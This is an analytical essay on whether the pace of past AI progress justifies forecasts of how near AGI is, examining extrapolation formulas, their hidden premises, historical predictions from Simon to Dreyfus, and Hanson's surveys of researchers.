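# Whether the state of AI research five years ago can be used to infer how near AGI is today

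## The argument from past progress and the premises it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Forecasters have few direct ways to find out how far away it is, so many of them compare what AI could do some years ago with what it can do now, and infer from the difference how long the rest will take. An inference of this kind is an *argument from past progress*. People have argued this way for decades. The essay *My argument against AGI* cites a 1960 paper on a US Air Force forecast of human-level machines by 1980, and traces that forecast to the still common thought "look how much progress we have made".

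People make the argument in three forms. The most common is that progress was fast, so AGI is near. Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued almost exactly this in *AGI in sight* (2023). They wrote that many obstacles to AGI had remained five years earlier, but that developers had since produced capable game-playing agents, reliable image and speech models, and better robots. They could think of no remaining obstacle that would take more than six months of serious effort to overcome, and they saw a significant probability of AGI within five years. The late-2024 essay *AI is Racing Forward* quotes similar reasoning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that "if you just eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", AGI seems due by 2026 or 2027.

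Others use the same reasoning to conclude that AGI is far away, because progress has been slow. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025) describes the steps between OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini as moderate and progress as "slow and incremental", and gives this as one reason to expect no AGI by that date.

Some people argue, without measuring progress, that AGI is far off because it looked far off five years ago and still does. Old predictions lend this some support. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a correction by the research group AI Impacts, still found a similar pattern for most groups of forecasters, at 10 to 25 years. If the predicted wait stays the same as the years pass,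 that is a good reason to distrust forecasts. It is a much weaker reason to think AGI is far away, because predictions that carry no information about the date don't support a late date either. The predicted wait has also shortened recently. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the first general AI system in 2062, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that estimates keep getting closer.

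### What counts as AGI, and what AI can do in December 2026

How near AGI is depends on how it is defined. Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago, but by others still lacks essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models, arguing that mastery of language let them do an open-ended range of things. On that view AGI has already arrived, so the speed of recent progress does not affect how near it is. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, does not apply the term to systems that must read the whole internet to learn what they know. By his standard, higher test scores may be weak evidence of progress toward AGI, since a model can score higher without learning more efficiently.

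"Today" means December 2026. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said that the AGI era had begun (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, both said that AGI was here. Neither named a test for AGI, and no generally accepted one exists, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which gathers the evidence. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI says that a stronger internal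 model produced the proposed proof and that Astra then formalised and checked it. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra only does faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### The argument as a formula

Suppose a single number measures how capable AI is. Call its value five years ago x1, its value now x2, and the value at which AGI lies G. The yearly rate of progress r and the time left T are then

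r = (x2 − x1) / 5

T = (G − x2) / r

Substituting the first line into the second gives T = 5 × (G − x2) / (x2 − x1). The time left is five years times the ratio of the distance remaining to the distance covered. Past progress gives only the denominator of that ratio. A large rise over five years makes T small unless the distance remaining is even larger, and a small rise makes T large unless AGI is close. A score that rose from 20 to 24 would take 95 more years to reach 100, but only 7.5 to reach 30.

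The formula assumes *linear* growth, meaning equal amounts in equal periods. Many measures of AI have instead grown *exponentially*, by equal percentages in equal periods, and for these one compares ratios in place of differences:

T = 5 × ln(G / x2) / ln(x2 / x1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a score that rose from 20 to 60 in five years. Read as linear growth, it gained 8 points a year. Read as exponential growth, it tripled, which comes to about 25% a year. The table shows the time left under each reading for two guesses about where AGI lies.

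| Level of AGI (G) | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 years | about 2.3 years |
| 300 | 30 years | about 7.3 years |

The same two observations give estimates of anything from 2.3 to 30 years. Raising the score assumed to mark AGI from 100 to 300 adds 25 years if growth is linear but only five if it is exponential, because a score that triples every five years takes five years to go from 100 to 300. Uncertainty about where AGI lies on the scale therefore affects the estimate much less under exponential growth than under linear growth. It matters even less under *superexponential* growth, where the percentage growth itself rises from one period to the next.

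### Four premises

People rarely write out the formula in conversation, and they leave many of its premises unstated. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen complains that people point to the many tasks AI has newly mastered and conclude that it will soon master truly novel ones too, without saying what justifies the step. Writing out the formula makes it possible to identify the missing premises.

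The argument subtracts and divides, so it needs the *scale premise*, that a single measure covers past AI, present AI and AGI in units that can be added and divided. On the linear reading, the step from 20 to 40 must be as large as the step from 40 to 60. The exponential reading also requires a true zero. If a test designer added 100 points to every score in the example, moving AGI from 100 to 200, the linear estimate would stay at 5 years but the exponential estimate would rise from 2.3 to 3.9 years.

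In the comments under *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, the post's writer and a reader disagreed about whether to measure progress in points or in proportion. The writer observed that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had all scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that almost anyone can solve, and took this as a lack of progress. The reader answered that later models had gone from 0.8% to 4% in about a year, which is more than two doublings. The writer replied that going from one sandwich today to two tomorrow is also astronomically fast growth. Both had read the scores correctly. Near the bottom of a scale, the same gain can be tiny in points and enormous in proportion, and we can't tell from the scores which measure tracks ability. Later results favored the reader's view. The AGI Society reports that by September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% with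 software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

A writer can also assume the scale premise without stating it, through a choice of words. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* starts from a seven-month doubling in the difficulty of the tasks that models complete and concludes that AI becomes over three times more capable each year. The doubling is in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The multiplication is right, but completing tasks three times as long shows three times the capability only if capability is proportional to task length, which is a further assumption.

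A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, covers a limited range of difficulty. Once the best models score near its maximum, the benchmark is *saturated* and can no longer be used to tell those models apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to get around this by using a statistical model to place many AI systems and many benchmarks on one scale, so that a weak old model can be compared with a strong new one even where no single test suits both.

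The *endpoint premise* is that we know G, the position of AGI on such a ruler. *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving very fast but still a long way from land. It argues that the remaining distance is large on the grounds that developers test AI on tasks that are easy to score. In late 2024 nobody would have considered asking an AI to fix a failing team or manage a class of eight-year-olds, so the tests didn't show what such work would require. One reader objected that AI couldn't do many of these tasks because it lacked access, for instance to the team's e-mails, not because it lacked intelligence. If so, G is closer than the essay's list of tasks suggests. The economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate the endpoint by asking researchers what share of the distance their fields had covered.

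Estimates of G also move as AI improves. Before there were decent chess programs, only people were known to play chess, so it was natural to suppose that chess required general intelligence. Then programmers solved chess with methods that had very little to do with general intelligence. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that, in general, solving a problem reveals how it differed from AGI. If so, critics of AI who raise their estimates of G are partly learning from progress, though some surely do move the goalposts, as they are often accused of doing. AGI can also seem equally far away year after year while AI advances, because if x2 and the best estimate of G rise by the same amount, the gap between them does not change. The people who run the ARC tests allow for this in advance by warning that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI.

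The *rate premise* is that the past rate of progress, or a known change in it, will continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that extrapolation cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus, but that several independent trends deserve more confidence when they agree. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard goes further and agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that extending a trend without a theory of its cause amounts to believing in magic. Bouchard gives two examples, and rejects both, to show how arbitrary such extrapolation can be. Someone with a vague sense that AI has made great progress will predict more of it, while someone who sees hardly any progress on particular problems, such as learning continually after training ends, could use the same method to predict that the solutions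 will take centuries.

The objection is fair against a bare trend line, but it is weaker when a forecaster can name what drives the trend and check the method against the record. If applied in September 2024, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed, though the paper acknowledges that a change in the drivers could make its forecast wrong. In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski attributed the trend to changes in training methods. Demski granted that models that only imitate human text should stall at about the human level, but said the laboratories had twice raised that ceiling, in 2022 by training on people's ratings of answers and in 2024 by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Two such changes in a few years are some reason to expect another, but they do not show that it will come soon enough to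 continue the trend.

The argument also needs the *completeness premise*, that the measure leaves out nothing AGI requires. Without it, even a good scale with a known endpoint and a steady trend can mislead. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as logical assertions, shows what happens when only this premise fails. According to a comment under the essay *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Cyc held 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and the number was doubling every six years. At that pace it would reach 100 million in 2032 and, it was hoped, know as much as a typical human. The measure had countable units, a numerical endpoint and exponential growth. The commenter nevertheless judged the project doomed, because a store of assertions does not contain the algorithms of a general intelligence, and counting assertions would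 never reveal that gap.

Conjecture's claim that no obstacles remained runs into the same difficulty. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen answers that a bridge does not hold weight merely because nothing blocks it from doing so, since somebody has to supply everything a working bridge needs. The essay applies this point to forecasts based on growing inputs such as computing power. These forecasts are valid only if every necessary input is growing, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that deep new ideas about intelligence are among the fast-growing ones. A defender can reply that researchers may soon find a missing ingredient. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, o1, needed a new training method as well as more computing power, and OpenAI found such a method. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how quickly researchers find new ideas, which a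 chart of scores does not show.

### Proof and evidence

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, and *sound* if its premises are also true. The argument from past progress is valid once its four premises are written out, because the conclusion follows from them by arithmetic. Nobody can be certain that all four are true for any measure of AI now in use, or therefore that the argument is sound.

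The argument from past progress does not have to prove that AGI is near, because the question is one of probability. When a correspondent objected that nothing guarantees AI's rapid advance will continue, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed but replied that a guarantee is the wrong threshold. A forecast should be judged by how strongly the evidence supports it, and evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance, then learns that scores have tripled in five years. If such a rise is twice as probable when AGI is within ten years as when it is not, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability from 20% to 33%. If it is equally probable either way, the probability stays at 20%. Doubts about the four premises move the estimate back towards 20%, but usually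 not all the way.

The dispute between Benson-Tilsen and Demski is largely of this kind. Demski gave AGI by 2030 about a 60% chance. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the laboratories' current work would lead to AGI by then, but said that an estimate of 15% would have seemed far less strange than 60%. Benson-Tilsen could not see how a list of newly mastered tasks justified so much confidence.

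An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose the score rose from 20 to 60 in the last five years. A forecaster assumes linear growth, believes that AGI corresponds to a score of 100, and predicts it will arrive in five years. AGI actually corresponds to 300, but progress speeds up and the score grows fivefold in the next five years, after tripling in the last five. AGI then arrives on the predicted date because the forecaster's errors about the endpoint and the growth rate cancel out.

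So refuting "AGI is near because progress was fast", or the pessimist's version of that argument, does not show that its conclusion is false. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose 2025 essay drew the comment about Cyc, writes that progress has been historically fast, but that this does not mean AI will reach AGI soon or at all, and that one disappointing model does not put major advances years away. *AI is Racing Forward*, which argues from the sceptical side, says the tasks that AI could not yet attempt suggest, but do not prove, that AGI is a long way off. A critic who concludes that AGI is distant needs evidence about the distance, just as the optimist does.

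## Early AI programs as first steps toward human intelligence

People were already arguing from past progress when AI was only a few years old, citing a handful of programs that did things only people had done before. By 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Trying every possible proof would have taken far too long, so the program used *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try. Two years later the same researchers' General Problem Solver compared its current situation with its goal, chose an action that would reduce the difference, and repeated the process. It could solve a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without anyone being eaten.

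By 1955, Arthur Samuel's draughts program played a fairly interesting game, and after Samuel gave it a way to learn, it beat a former Connecticut champion. Even the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a scathing critic of the field, wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the early work on games was very impressive.

Machine translation drew the most money. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation, from Russian into English. The system had 250 words and six rules of grammar, but according to John Hutchins, it raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel estimated that the field had grown from the equivalent of about three full-time researchers and $10,000 a year in 1952 to more than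 200 researchers and $3 million in 1958.

### The forecasts and what became of them

In a November 1957 talk, which he published with Newell the next year, Simon announced that machines already existed "that think, that learn and that create". He said the range of problems they could handle would match the range of the human mind in a "visible future". He made four predictions for the next ten years, about chess, mathematics, music and psychology. In 1958 he added that reaching the problem-solving power he had in mind would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

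Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, made an argument in 1960 that almost fits the formula for the time left. He wrote that three years earlier, most people had thought no such program would exist by 1960, and that now hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. He treated the step from geometry to number theory as about the same size as the step from nothing to geometry, but nobody knew how to compare the two.

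The table also includes two broader forecasts that Brey (2001) reports in *Hubert Dreyfus*, one by Simon in 1965 and one by Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1967.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Simon, 1957: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed, but true by 2026 at the latest |
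| Simon, 1957: critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon, 1957: most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed, though the idea gained influence |
| Gelernter, 1960: machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
| Simon, 1965: computers can do any task a person can | 1985 | Missed |
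| Minsky, 1967: AI reaches all its important goals | Within a generation | Missed |

Simon predicted that a computer would become chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people concluded, according to American Heritage, that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. The win did not bring the wide range of abilities that Simon had expected to come with it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 clearly fulfilled his forecast for mathematics, whether or not any earlier candidates did. His psychology forecast was wrong about "most theories", but Brey credits the assumptions of early AI with giving rise to cognitive science in the 1970s and 1980s.

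The programs behind the forecasts did not develop into anything like general intelligence. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) recounts that Newell and a colleague retired the General Problem Solver in 1967. It quickly filled the computer's memory, and they expected conceptual difficulties to remain even on larger machines. Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Simon considered heuristics the core of human problem solving, so Wang's result suggests that proving these theorems required less of that ability than it had seemed to.

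### The first-step fallacy

In 1952 Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half of his working time on machine translation. In late 1958 he toured the American research centres and became convinced that early progress had created the illusion that a working system was near. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. This is an objection to the scale premise, because solving 90 problems out of 100 covers 90% of the distance only if the last ten are no harder than the rest.

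Bar-Hillel also made a much stronger claim, that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* relies on a short story, which Asia Times (2020) reprints, about a little boy who looks for his toy box and finds it "in the pen". A human reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. A dictionary and a grammar do not contain that knowledge, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine all the knowledge of this kind that a translator has. The linguist Margaret Masterman (1959) replied in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* that the argument nearly refuted itself, since English speakers did not understand the test sentence either.

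Bar-Hillel's practical judgement held up well. By the mid-1960s five US government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and in 1966 a government report found no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. He had also correctly identified something that the programs of 1960 lacked, but he was wrong to conclude that no program could acquire it. Language models now routinely translate the kind of sentence he thought no program could translate, without having been given a list of the sizes of pens and boxes.

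In 2012 Dreyfus generalized the mistake, which he credited Bar-Hillel with naming the *first-step fallacy*. He argued that calling a program a first step toward human intelligence assumes that a last step exists and that more steps of the same kind lead to it. He compared this to assuming that someone climbing a hill will reach the sky if they keep going, because they are always getting higher.

The image is an objection to the completeness premise. The hill ends, and going higher requires a means of flight, which climbing does not provide. This would be true even if the climber's pace were steady and we agreed on an altitude at which the sky begins. Height is also a good scale, since metres can be added and divided, but a record of metres climbed would not show this limit, just as a count of Cyc's assertions did not show what Cyc lacked.

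Dreyfus's comparison of early AI programs to the first steps up a hill toward the sky is persuasive partly because everyone already knows that hills don't reach the sky. Someone climbing a mountain to its summit also takes a first step, and early on, both climbers have the same evidence. Dreyfus is right that early success guarantees nothing, but it doesn't follow that a given line of work will stall. To show that it will, a critic has to name what is missing and explain why the approach can't supply it.

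Early success can also be evidence that an approach will reach the goal without guaranteeing it. If one approach in ten can reach the goal, and all of those start well but so do half of the others, then an approach that starts well has about an 18% chance of reaching the goal, up from 10%. On these numbers, Simon mistook a modest improvement in the odds for near certainty.

### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

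Dreyfus claimed in a 1965 paper that research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all begun with dramatic success and then run into unexpected difficulties. He inferred that digital computers were close to their limit. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and thought that research on two of them could not advance significantly without a completely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only known example.

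Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long and often rude MIT memo. His main complaint was that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable. He also asked how Dreyfus had measured the supposed stagnation. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the earliest work, so he could hardly have noticed later improvements. Papert added that Dreyfus had not asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. This last point has held up very well, since both Deep Blue and today's language models depend on far more computing power than anyone had in 1965.

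Papert's favourite example was chess. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and while one of his next papers was in press, Richard Greenblatt's program MacHack beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time. By 1972 he was calling MacHack saturated because it had lost every tournament game for two years, and he wrote that the limitations of digital computers would lead one to expect this. Dreyfus was also arguing from past progress, in this case a rate of zero. Extrapolating that rate would have wrongly predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue in 1997.

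Papert sorted the obstacles to an intelligent robot into four kinds. *Turing barriers* are things that no finite machine can do. *Theory barriers* exist because nobody yet knows how to do something, *economic barriers* because nobody will pay for the programming or the computers, and *people barriers* because too few talented researchers work on the problem. Any of the four can stop progress, but only a Turing barrier is permanent. Dreyfus's argument depended on the obstacle being permanent, which a record of slow progress can't establish.

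Papert was no better at judging which lines of work would stall. He defended Simon's ten-year chess forecast as a reasonable statement of a possible near-term goal. In 1969 he and Minsky published a book on perceptrons, simple neural networks that learn from examples. They proved that networks with a single layer could not compute certain functions without becoming absurdly large. They also gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the idea to more layers would be "sterile", though today's language models are neural networks with many layers. They did call the question of more layers an important research problem, but most of the field took it as settled. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, only a few lonely, underfunded groups still worked on neural networks by 1970.

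### Dreyfus's judgement after language models

In 2012 Dreyfus still saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible. He added that if AI were impossible, it would make no sense to talk of incremental progress toward it. That is true, but his judgement of the field now looks mistaken. Digital computers have succeeded in areas that he said would need another kind of machine, including chess and the use of ordinary language. He had also treated failures at translation and theorem proving as signs that AI was getting nowhere, so by the same reasoning later successes at those tasks have to count as progress.

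Dreyfus has a better defence than this suggests. His main target was the belief that researchers could write intelligence down as explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and that approach did stall. The systems that eventually mastered language learn from examples instead. On this reading, the old approach reached its limit and researchers made progress by switching to a different one. But then Dreyfus's case against the old approach doesn't automatically apply to the new one. A critic of language models has to say what those models lack, and scores on tests of chess or translation will not settle whether they lack anything.

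### Arguing from failed predictions

Critics now argue that experts have wrongly promised human-level AI for about seventy years, so today's forecasts will fail too. Yarrow Bouchard made a version of this argument in 2025 with more recent examples. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021, and nine years later Bouchard saw no sign of it. Executives and engineers had promised fully autonomous cars everywhere long before 2025, and some of their companies had since given up. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Bouchard concluded that we should be sceptical of people who expect AI to soon go far beyond reading scans, driving and coding.

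Readers disputed some of these examples. One cited published crash data from the robotaxi company Waymo as evidence that driverless cars already do a significant amount of work. Bouchard answered that the cars operate only in restricted areas and with remote human support. Amodei maintained that the coding forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, while Bouchard took the forecast to be about all code. AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories. A forecast can miss its date, or fail as worded, even when the technology it describes is coming.

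A record of failed predictions, like a predicted wait that never shrinks, is a better reason to distrust confident dates than to think AGI is far away. Any technology that arrives after a long wait will have had failed predictions. Simon's chess forecast was 29 years overdue in 1996, the year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Bouchard's list also includes only optimists. A fair record would include Bar-Hillel's impossibility claim and chess master Adriaan de Groot's 1964 remark that he did not have much hope of substantial improvement in chess programs. It would also include forecasts that came true on time, which people rarely collect because nobody needs to explain them. Without those forecasts, we can't calculate how often forecasters are right.

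Even an unbroken run of failed forecasts supports only limited pessimism about the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, gives the next attempt a 1 in n + 2 chance of success after n failures. After 20 failed forecasts, the next would have a chance of about 4.5%. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, but the rule would give a figure as low as 0.1% only after 998 failures in a row. The rule also treats each forecast as a separate trial, but Simon, Minsky and Gelernter all relied on the same few programs and much the same approach, so their failures are closer to one mistake than to three.

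The evidence has changed too. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books objected that the old boasts and disappointments mattered less and less for judging AI's prospects, because researchers had become more cautious and varied in their methods. Today's forecasters can also point to much stronger systems than the Logic Theorist. If a forecast starts with a 4.5% chance and the new evidence is five times as probable when AGI is near as when it is not, the chance rises to about 19%. Whether the evidence is five times as probable depends on what language models can and cannot do, not on Simon's record. Bouchard's low figure rests mainly on arguments about these abilities, such as that language models handle novelty badly, and Byrnes disputed it by pointing to how fast those models had developed since 2018.

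## Researchers' estimates of how much of the distance has been covered

Simon and Gelernter judged AI's progress largely from programs they had written themselves. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson took a more systematic approach, asking experienced researchers how much of the way to human-level ability their own branch of AI had come in twenty years. He calculated from their answers that the rest would take two to four centuries. Larger groups of researchers have since answered the same question, and by the same calculation most of their answers imply a few decades.

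### Hanson's question

Hanson worked in AI at Lockheed and then at NASA until 1993. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, the demonstration that most impressed him was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated about 27% of the sentences as true and 8% as describing an event that mattered. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that AI had come 5 to 10% of the way from its abilities of twenty years earlier to human level, at least in the areas he knew best, without noticeably speeding up. The few others he asked at the conference, all with twenty years in the field, roughly agreed.

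If f is the share covered in twenty years and the rate stays the same, the whole distance takes 20 / f years and the time left is

T = 20 × (1 − f) / f

This again uses the linear formula, with the starting point at 0 and human level at 1. An answer of 10% in 20 years implies 200 years in all, with 180 to go, while 5% implies 400 years, with 380 to go. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". In his book *The Age of Em*, he estimated that it would take two to four centuries for half of AI's subfields to reach human level. He expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer, because it would probably need most of the subfields.

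The method is attractive because it needs no benchmark. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a problem judges both the scale and the endpoint. Over the next five years Hanson asked more people, usually after a talk or at a workshop, until he had about fifteen answers. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, since a field redefined around its successes would seem to have come further than it had. The table takes some of the answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) and adds the time left according to the formula.

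| Subfield | Respondent | Share covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
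| Constraint satisfaction (such as timetabling) | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level before the 20 years began | 0 |

When the estimated share is small, the forecast is very sensitive to the respondent's guess. Answering 4% instead of 5% adds a hundred years, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell 4% of the way to human-level analogy from 5%. Near the middle of the scale, answering 50% instead of 51% adds less than a year.

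The answers on acceleration also changed while Hanson was collecting them. Nobody he asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. From 2014 onward, four of the six people who addressed the point said that progress had sped up. Henry Kautz, speaking about language, and Jeff Legault, speaking about robotics, dated the change to the previous five years. David Kelley, an expert in big data, dated it to the previous two or three. An average over twenty years would only partly reflect such a recent change.

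### The same question put to more people

AI Impacts included a version of Hanson's question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. It asked them how far their area had progressed, as a fraction of the distance from where it stood when they started working in it to software with roughly human-level abilities at its tasks. AI Impacts dropped answers of 100% or more, which left 107. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) then extrapolated these answers and Hanson's from a common starting date of 2020.

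| Respondents | Median years left from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016 survey, narrower subfields | 44 | 2064 |

An answer of 5% in 2012 implies 380 more years, and eight of those had passed, which gives the figure of 372 years. All the other figures are much lower, even though the method is the same. If researchers were using the same scale for their percentages, we would expect closer agreement, or at least an explanation for the differences.

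Part of the explanation is probably that progress sped up. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said it had. Suppose a field started at 0 twenty years ago and human level is 100. The field gained 1 point a year for fifteen years and then 5 points a year for the last five, so it now stands at 40. A researcher who has been there the whole time has seen 40 of 100 points in twenty years and would extrapolate to 30 more years. A colleague who arrived five years ago, when the field stood at 15, has seen 25 of the remaining 85 points and would extrapolate to 12 more years. They agree on the field's history and on where human level lies, but they average the rate of progress over different periods. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have witnessed.

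Acceleration does not explain every difference in the table. Respondents who answered for machine learning as a whole implied human level twelve years sooner than those who answered for a narrower subfield. If human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in each subfield, the estimate for the whole field should be the longer one. Among 2016 respondents with the twenty years' experience Hanson required, the median was still 142 years, compared with his 372, but only eight people met that requirement, too few for a dependable median. Hanson also asked about fields, such as analogical reasoning, that were not in the 2016 sample.

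The scale premise is doubtful here because a respondent who answers "five percent of the way" has to decide privately what the other 95% consists of, and nothing ensures that two people's percentages can be compared. The method also needs a rule for getting from subfields to AI as a whole. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, and pointed out that this could be wrong in either direction. A few very successful subfields might be enough, or AGI might require a subfield that nobody has started yet.

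*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the surveys of 2022 and 2023, which asked the question again. In 2023 the median extrapolation reached human level in 19 years, in the early 2040s. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so many of them were comparing AI in 2023 with AI five years earlier. Most had also seen progress accelerate, so Grace and colleagues considered 19 years an overestimate for the respondents' areas.

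### Compound growth and the reply by Xu and Shulman

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, replied to Hanson in 2021. He began with an example in which $1 grows at 10% a year and its owner is waiting for it to reach $10 billion. After 217 years it reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target. Someone who reasoned as Hanson did would multiply by ten and expect the full amount to take about 2,170 years. The money reaches $10 billion after 241 years, only 24 years later, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of nine.

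The forecaster could have avoided the mistake by counting tenfold increases instead of dollars. Growing from $1 to $10 billion takes ten such increases, so on this *logarithmic* scale the money is 10% of the way when it reaches $10. That takes 24 years, so the forecast for the whole would be 240 years, which is about right.

Hanson's respondents did not say which kind of scale they had in mind, but their remarks on acceleration give a clue. If the share of the distance covered had doubled every five years, four fifths of the gain over twenty years would have come in the second decade, and people would surely have noticed. The researchers Hanson asked in 2012 reported steady progress, so the savings example does not match what they thought they had seen. It fits the 2016 survey better, where two thirds of respondents reported acceleration.

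Xu's second argument is a reduction to absurdity, and it works whichever scale the respondents had in mind. Hanson's figure depends on progress continuing as it had over the previous twenty years. In those years the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold, so continuing as before would mean continuing that growth too. Xu made a cautious estimate of where this leads, leaving out the rising share of the economy that goes into AI:

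- World output growing by 3.5% a year for 372 years would multiply spending on the largest training run (the computation that produces a model) by about 10^5.
- The price of computation, falling tenfold every 7.7 years, would let each dollar buy about 10^48 times as much.
- Together these multiply the computing power of the largest training run by about 10^53.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so the largest training run in 2392 would use about 10^76. Xu reckoned this was vastly more computation than the whole evolution of animal and human intelligence took. It is very hard to believe that people, who can design, test and copy from nature, would need so much more than evolution, which had no engineers or plan, so Xu rejected the estimate that requires it. The same calculation for the 142 years from the experienced respondents of 2016 gives 10^43 operations, which Xu called more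 arguable but still extremely high.

One objection is that evolution may have been lucky. Observers can only exist where intelligence has evolved, so our existence does not show that the same amount of trial and error would usually succeed. Xu and Shulman doubted that this selection effect hides much extra difficulty, partly because evolution has produced similar traits independently in separate lineages. Xu acknowledged that the trends would also run into physical limits long before 2392. That makes the extrapolation unrealistic, but the figure of 372 more years of business as usual came from Hanson's method.

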